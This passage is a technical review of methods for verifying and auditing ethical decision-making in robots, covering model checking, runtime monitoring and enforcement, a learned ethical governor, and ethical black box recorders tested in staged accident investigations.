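They argue that three options are sufficient because the planner generates three. But in the rescue trials the robot compared five options, the planner's three plus A and B, so the model check didn't cover the choice the robot faced. Five options form ten pairs and about 4 × 10¹⁷ combinations, and this method could hardly search them all, even without the impossible ones.

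### An argument for any number of options

A short argument covers every case. The robot chooses *x* only if *x* beats every other option, and *x* beats *y* only if the first line of the ranking that separates them favours *x*. So if the robot has chosen *x*, then for any other option *y*, the first line that separates the two favours *x*.

- If *y* were better for the human, line 1 would favour *y*, so *x* wouldn't have beaten it. This gives the human-safety property.
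- If *y* follows the order better, line 2 favours *y*. Then *x* can only have won on line 1, by being better for the human. This gives the obedience property.
- If *y* is safer for the robot, line 3 favours *y*. Then *x* must have won on line 1 or line 2. This gives the self-protection property.

The argument involves only two options at a time, so it holds for any number of options. Its only assumption is that *x* can't be both better and worse than *y* on the same line.

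However, a robot that never chose anything would also satisfy all three properties. Bremner and colleagues therefore added a fourth property, that the robot eventually chooses one of its options. When they made no assumptions about the inputs, AJPF quickly found a counterexample to this property.

A best option always exists if the comparison has no ties and is transitive, meaning that if *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, then *x* beats *z*. One can find it by going through the list and keeping the winner so far. The final winner beats every option after it in the list directly, and it beats every earlier option by transitivity. The capped distances make the robot's comparison transitive, but exact ties are still possible.

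With three options and the assumptions switched on, AJPF proved the fourth property in about three days. This result is weaker than it looks, because two of the assumptions together come close to assuming that a best option exists. One is that the robot's overall comparison is transitive, which concerns the program and not the world. The other is that walking and waiting times never tie. The informal proofs in the supplement give better support for the property, although Bremner and colleagues rely on the reversed definition in one of them. The conclusion still holds, because once two options are both good enough, nothing can beat either of them on that line.

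The general argument covers the rule as written, but a programmer could still put the lines in the wrong order or forget that line 2 applies only when line 1 is tied. The model check examines the program, and with two options it would expose either mistake in under a minute. Running it after every change and relying on the argument for longer lists therefore seems a better use of time than a three-day search. The Python loop that goes through the list also needs ordinary testing. The translation replaces it with a logical "for every other option", so neither method would catch a bug such as skipping the last option.

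### The grid that always saved someone

The team had good reason to leave the physical world out of the 2019 check. Dennis and colleagues had tried including it in 2015, using the five-by-five grid described earlier because AJPF needs a finite number of states. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each "human" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes blocked the robot's way. It did prove the weaker property that a "human" never fell in if the robot believed that he was in danger and that it had a safe path to him.

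Dennis and colleagues then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first "human" never fell, and the second fell with a probability of 0.71875, or 71.9%. The physical e-puck trials had gone very differently:

| Outcome | Grid model | 33 runs with e-pucks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither "human" fell | 28% | 9% |
| One fell | 72% | 48% |
| Both fell | 0% | 42% |

An engineer who had only the grid would conclude that the robot always saves at least one person.

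PRISM's calculation was correct, but the grid differed from the laboratory. On the grid the robot could get anywhere in one step, so turning from one "human" to the other, as it had done in the laboratory, would have lost it no time. The "humans" also moved at random on the grid, whereas the e-pucks drove steadily towards the hole. Even the 71.9% depended on the robot's arbitrary first move to the far corner. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have changed if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares.

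They also checked the decision step without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human falls, the robot falls, a human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases. AJPF proved, for example, that if the chosen action would lead to a human falling into the hole, so would every other action. This result doesn't depend on how anyone moves, so errors in the grid can't affect it.

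The 2019 check developed from this second approach. The team had also learned from the earlier work that ethical code is hard to model accurately when it is mixed in with the rest of a large Python program. BDIPython was partly a response to this problem. It encourages programmers to keep the ethical rules separate and lets software extract them automatically.

### The right call, a minute late

The Bristol properties contain no deadlines, so a robot could satisfy all of them and still choose too late to help. Calinescu and colleagues describe how to check a robot's design against SLEEC rules, which do contain deadlines.

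The engineers draw the robot's software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robotics. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the timed notation already used to check the rules for conflicts. A model checker then looks for a run of the design that breaks a rule. This check treats measures such as humanAssents specially, because a rule depends on their values but doesn't specify how the robot obtains them.

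The example is a design for the ALMI care robot in which the engineers have accidentally given finishing the current chore priority over emergencies. The tool finds this run:

| Minutes after the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| −1 | It is mealtime, the user isn't busy, and the robot tells her about the meal |
| 0 | The robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls |
| 3 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
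| 5 | The user assents, and the robot calls emergency support |

Rule R3 requires the robot to call within four minutes of the fall if the user assents, so the call is a minute late. The robot makes the right decision, and someone watching might not notice anything wrong. In this run, it takes two minutes to make the call after it abandons the chore, so it would have to drop the ingredients within two minutes of the fall to meet the deadline. The revised rule, R3', would expose the same fault because it keeps the four-minute deadline.

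Checking the rules against each other would not have found this fault, because it is in the design. Other tools can generate the robot's code from a verified RoboChart model, which gives programmers fewer chances to reintroduce the fault when coding by hand.

### Duties that a car might break

Ordinary model checking uses logics with terms for "always" and "eventually". In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) explain why the "ought" in "the car ought to change lanes" can't be treated as another kind of "always". Whatever is necessarily true is true (□*p* → *p*), so if □ meant "ought", every car would do what it ought to do. The logic would also be useless for working out what a car should do after breaking a rule, because it would rule that situation out.

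One approach to verifying a self-driving car's choices uses a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, in which duties come from the values of possible outcomes. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever other road users do, and better in at least one case. Roughly, the car ought to ensure something if every undominated action guarantees it.

The results depend heavily on the values. Take an invented case where another car is about to merge:

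| Action | The other car yields | The other car doesn't yield |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 5 | 5 |
| Continue | 8 | 0 |

Continuing could cause a crash, but it is better than braking if the other car yields, so neither action dominates and the car has no duty to brake. If the designers valued a smooth journey at 5 instead of 8, braking would dominate and become a duty. Most people would probably want the car to brake in both cases, so a designer using this logic has to choose the numbers as carefully as the Bristol team had to choose its thresholds.

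Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied the logic to part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars proposed by Intel. They showed that a car could follow the rules and still facilitate an accident. Unlike the Bristol result, this exposes a fault in the rules before anyone checks whether a car obeys them. They also built the first model checker for this logic and used it to test whether a published highway-driving controller had particular duties.

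Others have continued in this direction. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes how Ghosh and Smith classify a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking to analyse its behaviour as the context changes. It also describes a deontic logic that Priya and Rao have proposed for requirements that extend over time.

### Rules that fit together but leave something out

A care robot brings medicine to a competent adult, who refuses it, and the robot has to choose between accepting her decision and trying to change her mind. Dyoub and Lisi (2025) use this case in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* to distinguish whether the robot's rules are consistent with each other from whether they are the rules that experts want.

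The rules estimate the risk of physical harm from the severity of the patient's illness and her mental condition. If the risk is low, the robot accepts her refusal. If the risk is medium, the robot tries again later, and if the risk is high, it tries again at once. The rules use fuzzy logic, and each rule has a degree of certainty that scales down its conclusion.

Dyoub and Lisi checked the rules by turning them into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from conditions to conclusions. They split the rules into 12 simple steps. A search of the net found no dead ends, contradictions, loops or duplicates.

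They then compared the rules with a reference model that they had discussed with domain experts. The robot's rules lacked a factor for the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, as well as a rule that used this factor. For a moderately ill patient in a good mental state, the original rules would accept the refusal, whereas the reference model has the robot try again later if the long-term consequences are medium or high. Searching the original rules could not have revealed this difference because none of them referred to long-term consequences.

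After adding the missing parts, Dyoub and Lisi ran two numerical tests. In the first, "severely ill" was true to degree 0.9 and "bad mental condition" to degree 0.8. The formula takes the smaller number and multiplies it by the rule's certainty:

min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72

The rules passed the first test, which required the degree of "high risk" to exceed 0.70. They failed the second test because the degree of "try again later" also had to exceed 0.70 but was 0.64.

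That calculation seems to omit the certainty of the last rule. Multiplying by it, as the paper's formula does, gives 0.51. Under that formula, this route could never pass, because the two certainties of 0.8 would limit the answer to 0.64 even if every input were fully true. The fault may therefore lie in the experts' target rather than the robot's rules, so a reference model needs checking as much as the robot does.

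### Formal methods in the rest of robotics

Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* that model checking is the most common formal method in published work on robots. They narrowed 20,764 search results from 2007 to 2024 to 181 relevant papers. Of these, 130 used model checking, 24 used runtime verification, which checks a system while it runs, and 18 used theorem proving. Papers that combined several methods made up 17%, compared with 13% in an earlier survey.

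Only 31 of the 181 papers applied formal methods to a learned component such as a neural network, and no year had more than six. Interest has been growing since 2018, but there is still little of this work given how many robots now rely on learned components.

The survey probably exaggerates model checking's lead. The search terms named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, so papers using other methods were less likely to appear. Azaiez and colleagues also left out two large databases that didn't suit their search process. Their counts of papers aren't evidence of how well the methods worked or whether anyone uses the robots.

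Farrell and colleagues point out that social, legal and ethical properties are hard to express in existing modelling languages, because the designers of those languages didn't have autonomous systems in mind. This gap matters more for ethics, and it fits the examples above, where the properties mostly concern distances and deadlines.

They also discuss dividing a robot into parts, each with a stated assumption and a guarantee, and verifying each part by whatever method suits it. The Bristol decision step fits this pattern because it guarantees the best available option, assuming the simulation has compared the options correctly. The simulation would need its own guarantee, which would depend on the cameras.

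How to combine such results into an overall level of confidence is still an open question. If the simulation compared the options correctly 95% of the time, a proof about the decision step would not prevent errors in the other 5%. The proof still makes failures easier to trace, because engineers who trust the decision step can look for the fault in the predictions.

Researchers can also use the results of one verification method to correct another. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which a robot hands table legs to a person who is helping to assemble the table. The researchers used formal verification, simulated tests and physical experiments, and results from one method improved the models or requirements used in the others. The 2015 grid model could have been improved in the same way. It couldn't reproduce any of the 14 already recorded e-puck runs in which both "humans" fell,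 so it needed to include travel time before anyone relied on its probabilities.

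## Checking the robot while it works

A model checker proves properties of a robot in a modelled world. The check on the 2019 decision step needed almost no model of the world, because it tried every combination of answers that the simulation could give. This is rarely possible for larger programs, so engineers have to rule out some situations as unrealistic to let the search finish. If one of those situations arises, the proof no longer applies. A runtime monitor, which is software that watches the robot while it works, can at least report when something breaks a rule or an assumption.

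### One specification for the proof and the monitor

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car's cruise control in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (2018). The program receives four true-or-false inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. The model checker has to try all 16 combinations each time the program reads its sensors. Engineers can shrink the search by assuming, for example, that the driver accelerates only when it is safe.

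In a fuller version, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, let engineers write such assumptions in a small language close to English. It has three kinds of constraint:

- "When" means that one belief can hold only while another does. The car believes that the driver is accelerating only while it believes that the road is safe.
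- "Before" fixes an order. The driver must have accelerated at some point before the car reaches the speed limit.
- "Cause" ties an action to its result. If a Mars rover opens its camera mast, the next thing it learns must be that the mast is open.

Software turns these constraints into a formula that describes every permitted sequence of events. One program uses the formula to generate the world in which the model checker tests the robot. Another uses it to monitor the robot, comparing each real event with what the formula allows next. The monitor therefore checks for the situations that the proof left out, provided both programs translate the formula faithfully. In 2018 the team had not yet shown this for the program that generates the model checker's world.

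The assumptions cut the cruise control search from 7,378 states to 2,947, and its running time from about 12 minutes to four and a half. For a simulated Curiosity rover, the model checker ran out of memory without the assumptions but finished in 51 seconds with nine constraints.

The team then showed that a program proven safe in this way can still allow a crash. Many people think a car shouldn't override its driver, so the team removed the code that let the cruise control do so. The new program failed the check when the team made no assumptions about the world, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation stops the car from ever braking. It passed when they assumed that drivers don't do this. In a motorway simulator, someone playing the driver could still accelerate when it was unsafe and cause a crash. The monitor didn't prevent the crash, but it logged an error at the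 moment of the unsafe acceleration, so people can see what caused it.

The assumption is also poor. Because it is a "when" constraint, it requires the road to stay safe for as long as the driver accelerates. If the car in front braked suddenly while the driver was accelerating, the monitor would report a violation, and that must happen all the time on a real motorway. Violations are useful during testing. Ferrando and colleagues recommend revising the assumptions after each one, repeating the proof and monitoring again until the assumptions are safe.

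The monitor adds little overhead, taking 0.5 to 0.7 milliseconds per event however long the robot has been working. But it can miss a failure while the robot is waiting. When the researchers forced the rover's mast to stay shut, the monitor reported nothing until the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels. The "cause" constraint has no deadline, so if the rover had kept waiting for the mast, the monitor would not have reported the failure. The same could happen if a care robot's call to a nurse failed to connect and the robot kept waiting.

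### An assumption from the rescue

The Bristol robot's rescues work only if the person stops within 50 cm of the robot, as its simulation assumes. None of the modules that Bremner and colleagues describe checks this assumption, but an engineer could write it as a "when" constraint:

*when robot believes person_very_close it does not believe person_walking*

If "very close" means within 40 cm, the cameras have 10 cm of her walk in which to detect that she has stopped.

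| What happens | What the robot's beliefs show | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| She sets off towards the dangerous object | person_walking | Accepts this |
| She reaches 50 cm from the robot and keeps going | No change | Nothing to check |
| She comes within 40 cm | person_very_close, while person_walking still holds | Reports a violation |

The stand-in robot moves at 2 cm per second, so it takes five seconds to cover the extra 10 cm, and the alarm comes 20 seconds before it reaches the other robot. A real person walking at a metre per second covers the 10 cm in a tenth of a second, or three camera frames. The monitor might then wrongly flag people who had stopped, and a correct alarm would come only 0.4 seconds before a collision.

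This alarm would show that the robot's forecasts about this person are wrong. Without it, the robot plans a new interception every second and predicts each time that it will work. The alarm wouldn't undermine the 2019 proof, which didn't rely on how people move.

The simulation assumes that she doesn't know which objects are dangerous. This assumption is much harder to monitor, because a monitor can check only what the robot perceives, and the robot's sensors can't detect what a person knows.

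Monitoring can also extend what a robot can safely do. In an early example, *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) used a monitor to check design-time assumptions about a moving obstacle, and the system stayed safe in more conditions than those assumptions covered.

### From reporting to enforcing

Runtime enforcement goes further than monitoring by changing the robot's behaviour to keep it within the rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes one such system, SLEEC@run.time. Its example is a humanoid robot that must follow nine SLEEC rules as it guides people with diabetes through exercises and meals at a rehabilitation centre.

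The system repeats four steps. It first monitors the robot's sensors and turns the readings into conditions that the rules can use. For example, a reading of 26 °C or more becomes "the room is too warm". It then analyses which rules apply, plans what the robot must do, and executes the plan by sending the robot tasks that override the robot's own plans.

The rules are an abstract state machine, a formal model that a computer can both check and run. Nobody has to rewrite the checked rules as ordinary code, which removes a step where errors could enter. Staff can also upload a new version while the robot is in use, for instance to suit a different patient. The process calls for analysing the new rules first, and any proof that the robot's design obeyed the old rules would need repeating.

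### A resting patient and three defeaters

One rule covers a patient who has stopped exercising during a training session. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows him the next exercise. The rule has three defeaters, in this order:

1. If he did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages him.
2. If it has already encouraged him, it asks him on its screen how he wants to continue.
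3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it tells him that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

As in other SLEEC rules, the last defeater that applies takes priority, but the formal model also nests them, so that it considers each one only if all the earlier ones apply too. This gives some surprising results:

| Repetitions | Already encouraged? | In pain? | What the robot must do |
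|---|---|---|---|
| All done | No | No | Show the next exercise after a minute |
| Too few | No | No | Encourage him |
| Too few | Yes | No | Ask how he wants to continue |
| Too few | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |
| Too few | No | Yes | Encourage him |
| All done | No | Yes | Show the next exercise after a minute |

The robot first gives a pep talk to a patient who stops halfway through his set with a sprained ankle, and it gives another exercise to a patient who feels pain after finishing his set.

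The paper argues that the order is proportionate because it lets the robot tell a lack of motivation from a real problem and avoids needless interruptions. The paper leaves severe problems to the robot's ordinary software, outside the ethical rules. That seems risky when the enforcer's tasks override that software's plans. If the software had planned to fetch a nurse, the order to encourage the patient could replace that plan.

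A safer version would put pain in a separate rule. The engineers would also have to exclude patients in pain from the original rule. Otherwise the robot might call a nurse while showing the next exercise, because the model runs all its rules at once.

### What the 750 tests measured

The researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out what the rules required in each. The system's output matched the expected answer every time. The mean delay between a change in conditions and the robot receiving its instruction was 76.1 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 93 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took 1.7 milliseconds of the mean delay, and most of the rest was spent passing messages and running the surrounding software.

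They tested how the delay grows by building 110 artificial rulesets with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each default and each defeater as one clause. The rule engine's time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses makes it about four times slower. This slowdown probably won't matter in the near future, because the engine needed about 15 milliseconds for a ruleset about the size of the largest one they found in the literature, with 39 rules.

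The perfect score shows that the engine computes what the rules require, which matters because a bug there would have been serious. It can't show that the rules are right. The expected answers came from the same reading of the rules that the engine implements, so the test counts it as a success when the robot encourages a patient in pain who should get a nurse. The four experts who reviewed the rules were all academics who publish on SLEEC methods.

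The conditions were simulated too. A small wheeled robot fed them to the system, so no component had to recognise a tired face or count repetitions. On the humanoid robot, the team demonstrated only the rule about the resting patient. That prototype doesn't implement time limits, so the one-minute rest exists only in the model.

The measured delay also covers only the time until the instruction arrives. The robot must then reach what the paper calls a quiescent state, a stable point at which it can safely change what it is doing. A robot carrying a tray may have to put it down first. In the faulty ALMI design that Calinescu and colleagues describe, finishing a chore first delayed an emergency call by a minute, far longer than the measured 76 milliseconds.

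### A learned governor for robot arms

SLEEC@run.time can respond only to conditions that someone has written down. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* tries to avoid this limit with a trained model. A small language model, DistilBERT, reads a description of the arm's next task and estimates the probability *p* that it is unethical. The governor turns this into a risk score:

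*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*

*U*, the model's uncertainty, is 1 minus the larger of its two probabilities (acceptable and unacceptable). *V* is the variance of those two probabilities. If *R* is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task; otherwise it moves to a preset "safe pose".

The last two terms barely affect how the score varies. The two probabilities add up to 1, so *U* and *V* both depend on *p* alone. They also partly offset each other, because *U* is largest when the probabilities are equal and *V* when they are far apart. With the usual sample variance, which fits the range of scores in the paper, the two terms together always add between 0.075 and 0.1 to the score. The score rises steadily with *p*, so a threshold on *p* alone could produce the same decisions.

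The researchers trained the model on ETHICS, a dataset of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The results, apparently on the fifth of the data that they held back from training, were:

| | Model judged acceptable | Model judged unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unacceptable | 419 | 866 |

That is 73% correct. The model missed a third of the unacceptable actions and wrongly flagged 22% of the acceptable ones. The paper describes the governor as a conservative safety filter, but such a filter should miss fewer unacceptable actions, even if it wrongly flags more acceptable ones. The model had also begun to memorise its training examples. Its error measure on them fell from 0.62 to below 0.05, while on the held-back data it rose from 0.55 to nearly 1.75.

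The robot-arm test used simulated task descriptions. The paper reports no trial on a real arm, no value for the threshold and, despite its title, no response time. Its algorithm relies only on the comparison with the threshold and contains no symbolic rules about obligations. People can read the score but can't see why the model gave a task a high *p*.

A better model would presumably get more descriptions right, but even a correct description can omit what makes an action dangerous. For example, "pour the water" doesn't indicate whether someone's hand is under the kettle. The paper acknowledges this limit, and the governor is meant to work alongside ordinary physical safety controls.

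### When stopping is harmful

When a check fails, the robot can block the task, substitute another or stop. Blocking works well when the robot is about to start something optional, but much less well halfway through a movement. An arm steadying someone on the stairs shouldn't let go and return to a safe pose, and in the hole case, standing still lets the person fall in.

Drones that inspect mines face a version of this problem. Farrell and colleagues describe one that might lose its signal underground, where there is no GPS. It could hover only until its battery ran out, so the engineers gave it a way to retrace its route and land. They had to assess that manoeuvre as carefully as the mission itself, because flying into the mine's equipment could, at worst, cause a fire or an explosion.

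Handing over to a person is another common suggestion. Ferrando and colleagues list it in their 2018 paper, along with switching to a failsafe system or reasoning afresh about whether the situation is safe. Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, offers similar options but leaves open which to use. The cruise control example shows why the choice is hard. The driver broke the assumption by accelerating, so handing control to the driver would not help. A failsafe that braked would override the driver, which the engineers had designed the car not to do.

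The fallback should at least not depend on the assumption that has just failed. If a person doesn't stop when the Bristol robot gets in front of her, the robot could warn her aloud and call for help instead of getting in front of her again, which would work only if she stopped this time.

Substitution usually seems best when someone has prepared a good substitute. Under one of its rules, the rehabilitation robot tries to gently wake a patient who is asleep at mealtime, and alerts a nurse if the patient is still asleep after five minutes. The nurse can do things the robot can't, and the deadline limits how long the robot keeps trying. Designers of guardrails for language-model planners also need such substitutes, because refusing a plan doesn't supply a better one.

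### When perception is wrong

All these systems act on what the robot believes. If the rehabilitation robot mishears "my knee hurts", the rule engine will correctly apply the rule for a patient who isn't in pain, and a monitor that reads the same beliefs won't detect the error.

Some errors can be detected because they produce contradictory beliefs, such as that a mast is both open and closed. Engineers can also monitor the quality of the data. Farrell and colleagues report on a robot arm for catching space debris, with 20 requirements covering matters such as the validity of its camera data and where it touched the target. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had introduced deliberately. Trials on a physical testbed also revealed hardware limits affecting requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

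The monitor can be faulty too. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, notes that monitors are often easier to verify than the robots they check because they are simpler. But it describes a monitoring framework for ROS, the software many robots use to pass messages between their parts. The framework's developers couldn't verify it without a model of ROS.

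A more ambitious method doesn't require checking whether each perception is true. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from a model of everything except the sensors and the neural network that interprets them. Software computes which sequences of network outputs would guarantee that the whole system stays safe, and the monitor treats any other sequence as an error. A wrong output is then acceptable as long as it can't lead to harm. For the rescue robot, however, that model would include the person, so the engineers would again have to assume something about whether she stops.

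## Recording decisions and investigating incidents

If the person walks round the robot and still falls into the hole, a runtime monitor may have reported a broken assumption a second earlier, but its report wouldn't show why the robot chose to stand where it did. An investigator would have to reconstruct that decision from whatever data the robot kept.

The 2019 robot had an ethical black box, a recorder that keeps a time-stamped log of a robot's sensor data, internal state and decisions. The ethical layer ran about once a second, and each time the recorder stored:

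- the positions of the robots and objects, from the tracking cameras
- the options it considered
- the simulation's scores for each option
- everything the agent program believed
- the rule it carried out
- the result of each comparison between options
- the task it chose and passed on to the controller

Bremner and colleagues took their accounts of the robot's decisions in the five NAO trials directly from these logs.

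### Rebuilding a rescue

In the fourth trial, the robot had an order to walk to A, the dangerous object, and the person was heading there too. With the distances from the earlier worked example, which are invented, one second of the log might contain the following:

| Log entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Positions | The person is walking towards A |
| Options from the controller | Walk to A, walk to B |
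| Person's distance from danger | 0.5 m under both options |
| Beliefs | A person has ordered the robot to A; proactive options are needed |
| Rule carried out | Call the planner |
| New options | Meeting points i1, i2 and i3 |
| Person's distance from danger | 1.9, 1.6 and 1.2 m |
| Robot's distance from A | 1.4, 1.1 and 0.7 m |
| Comparisons | i2 beats A, B and i3 on the person's safety, and beats i1 on obedience |
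| Task chosen | Walk to i2 |

An investigator can see from these entries that the robot got in the person's way on purpose and that it picked i2 over i1 because of its order.

If only the camera data survives, an investigator sees the robot walk towards A, the person stop when it gets close, and the robot carry on to A. The investigator could reasonably conclude that the robot was following its order and happened to get in her way, since the positions are as consistent with that as with a rescue.

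The first two trials are an even clearer case, because they differed only in whether the robot had been ordered to walk to A. The order came from the experiment's script, so no camera or microphone could have picked it up, but it appears in the log as a belief.

A log can also settle questions about a published account. In the third trial, the robot had no order and chose i1, the safe meeting point further from A. Bremner and colleagues write that it initially behaved the same way in the fourth trial. Under the ranked rules, its behaviour should have changed slightly, because obedience outranks self-protection and i2 is closer to A. The researchers may mean only that the robot intercepted the person again, or the robot may not have followed its ranking. The logged comparison between i1 and i2 would show which explanation is correct.

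The published list of log entries doesn't include the thresholds or the software version, so an investigator might not be able to reproduce the robot's choice from the scores. If the robot's map marked the wrong object as dangerous, the log would contain the same mistake.

### The case for a flight recorder

Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They argued that investigators need such a record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so to establish who is responsible. They also argued that the public is unlikely to trust robots without one.

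Winfield (2019), in *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, went further and said the law should require the recorder. His example is a grandmother who lives alone with a care robot. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor while the robot wanders aimlessly. The robot failed to call for help, and the bruises on her legs suggest that it ran into her. Her family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what happened, and the manufacturer might not have kept anything useful.

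The argument about investigation is hard to dispute, but the one about trust is weaker, because people don't trust aircraft just because they carry a recorder. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues accept this in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*. They treat the whole investigation, including its witnesses and experts, as the safety mechanism, and warn against taking a robot's own account at face value.

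Charisi and colleagues add that the recorder should store the internal states of the ethical governor just before an accident. They want regulators to require a single standard recorder for driverless cars.

### The 2022 draft standard

A common format would let investigators read any robot's log without first learning how its maker stores data. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a first draft of one, numbered 0.1, and invited comments. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect what the robot does. There are three types of record:

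| Record | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | The robot's name and manufacturer, and the person responsible for it |
| Data data | One | How many robot records there are, and the dates of the oldest and newest |
| Robot data | As many as fit | Motor positions, sensor readings, sound clips, camera frames, users' commands, the robot's replies and its decisions |

The recorder stores each decision as a four-digit code and a short reason. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left, and the recorder stores code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". Each manufacturer or operator chooses its own codes, so an investigator would also need the list of what the codes mean.

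The decision field is optional, as is every field for sensors and motors. A record containing little more than its own size, the time and a checksum would comply. The draft also has no fields for the options a robot rejected, their scores or the robot's beliefs. Manufacturers could put these in the text of the reason or in fields of their own design, but each would do it differently, which defeats the purpose of a standard. The 2019 robot recorded far more of its reasoning than the draft requires.

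The suggested recording intervals are also coarse. The recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera frames every ten seconds, and commands as they arrive. The 2019 robot made a decision every second, so recording its decisions every two seconds would miss half of them. A person walking at one metre per second covers ten metres between camera frames.

When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest record, so how far back the log goes depends on the storage size. The draft's sample camera frame is about 307 kilobytes. One frame every ten seconds comes to about 2.7 gigabytes a day, which would fill a 32-gigabyte card in 12 days. The draft has no rule for preserving records after an accident. If the robot stayed in use and the grandmother's family didn't ask about the bruises for two weeks, the pictures from that afternoon would be overwritten.

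Security is the weakest part of the draft. The draft defines the recorder as a system for "securely recording" data, but it protects each record only with a non-cryptographic checksum, a short number calculated from the record's contents. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but a forger can change a record and calculate a new checksum to match.

It also can't reveal an entry that was wrong when it was recorded. In the draft's sample log, a user's command to run again has the same time stamp as the earlier command to halt, which is about 11 seconds too early. This is presumably a copying error, but a similar error in a real log could leave investigators unsure whether the user had stopped the robot before it hit someone.

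These are faults in a first draft. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes the draft as incomplete because it covers only the data and their format. The project planned further versions, but RoboTIPS's *publications and useful links*, which runs to February 2025, lists only the 2022 version.

### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, a five-year project led from Oxford that began in 2019, tested the recorder by staging accidents and having people investigate them. Volunteers played the victim and the witnesses, so the investigators, who weren't told what had happened, could interview them.

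In a pilot in April 2022, five colleagues from the Bristol laboratory acted out the first accident, the grandmother's. A man played the grandmother, so Rose was renamed Ross, and only he knew the full story beforehand. The others played the neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the housing manager. Two investigators from Oxford inspected the scene and a Pepper humanoid robot, read the robot's log and interviewed everyone. Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, reports that they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, although the testimony was "not always reliable". Winfield did not disclose what that part was because the team planned to repeat the exercise.

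The repeat, in July 2022, used five volunteers and two new investigators, an expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that they also got the right answer. Neither account describes what the robot had done, so it's hard to judge how difficult the investigation was.

In June 2023 the project investigated a mock case of psychological harm. In the scenario, a young girl had become so attached to a robot dog that it caused her stress, and a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, because acting out the harm to a child would have been unethical and impractical. The investigators found the cause by combining interviews with the log.

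*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account. It describes a simulated accident in February 2024 with a powered exoskeleton, a wearable robot that helps a worker lift heavy boxes. Paul, who is wearing the exoskeleton, gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and carries on without a supervisor. A box falls on his face and knocks him out.

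| Question | Witnesses | Log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said yes, Paul said no | No arm movement, but the muscle data was missing | Undecided |
| Why did the box fall? | Paul said the exoskeleton stopped responding; his manager blamed his state of mind | Every reading dropped to zero | Power failure, with high confidence |

Because of a fault that day, the recorder had stored nothing from the muscle-activity sensors, so the investigators couldn't be confident that Paul hadn't pushed. Even full data might not have settled the question. The recorder took only one reading a second, so it could miss a quick shove. Its movement data covered only the elbows, which don't have to bend when someone pushes with their shoulder or body weight.

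The investigation of the power failure relied on both the log and the witnesses. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros in the log unambiguous evidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, but they also report that participants in the discussion afterwards realised a row of zeros could equally mean a fault in the recorder. The testimony makes a power loss much more likely, because Paul felt the exoskeleton stop responding and the paramedic found it too stiff to move. Without the log, though, it would have been hard to rule out the manager's theory that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

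The suggested remedy is a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. If the heartbeat stopped while the recorder kept writing time stamps, investigators would know to examine the robot. The recorder would need its own power supply for this to work.

The investigators also struggled to interpret the data and asked for software that could plot or replay it. They thought they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask sharper questions. But they saw a risk in that, because a log is persuasive and records only part of what happened. To address this, one investigator could take first statements while another reads the log, and both could then hold a second round of interviews.

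These exercises show that a log can help, and they turned up practical faults that a paper exercise would have missed. They don't show how much a log helps, because no second team investigated the same accident without one. The investigators also weren't always outsiders. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) set out the original plan, which was to exclude the project's own researchers. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, co-wrote that plan. He is an expert on accident investigation and hadn't been briefed on the scenario, but he already knew what the recorder was for.

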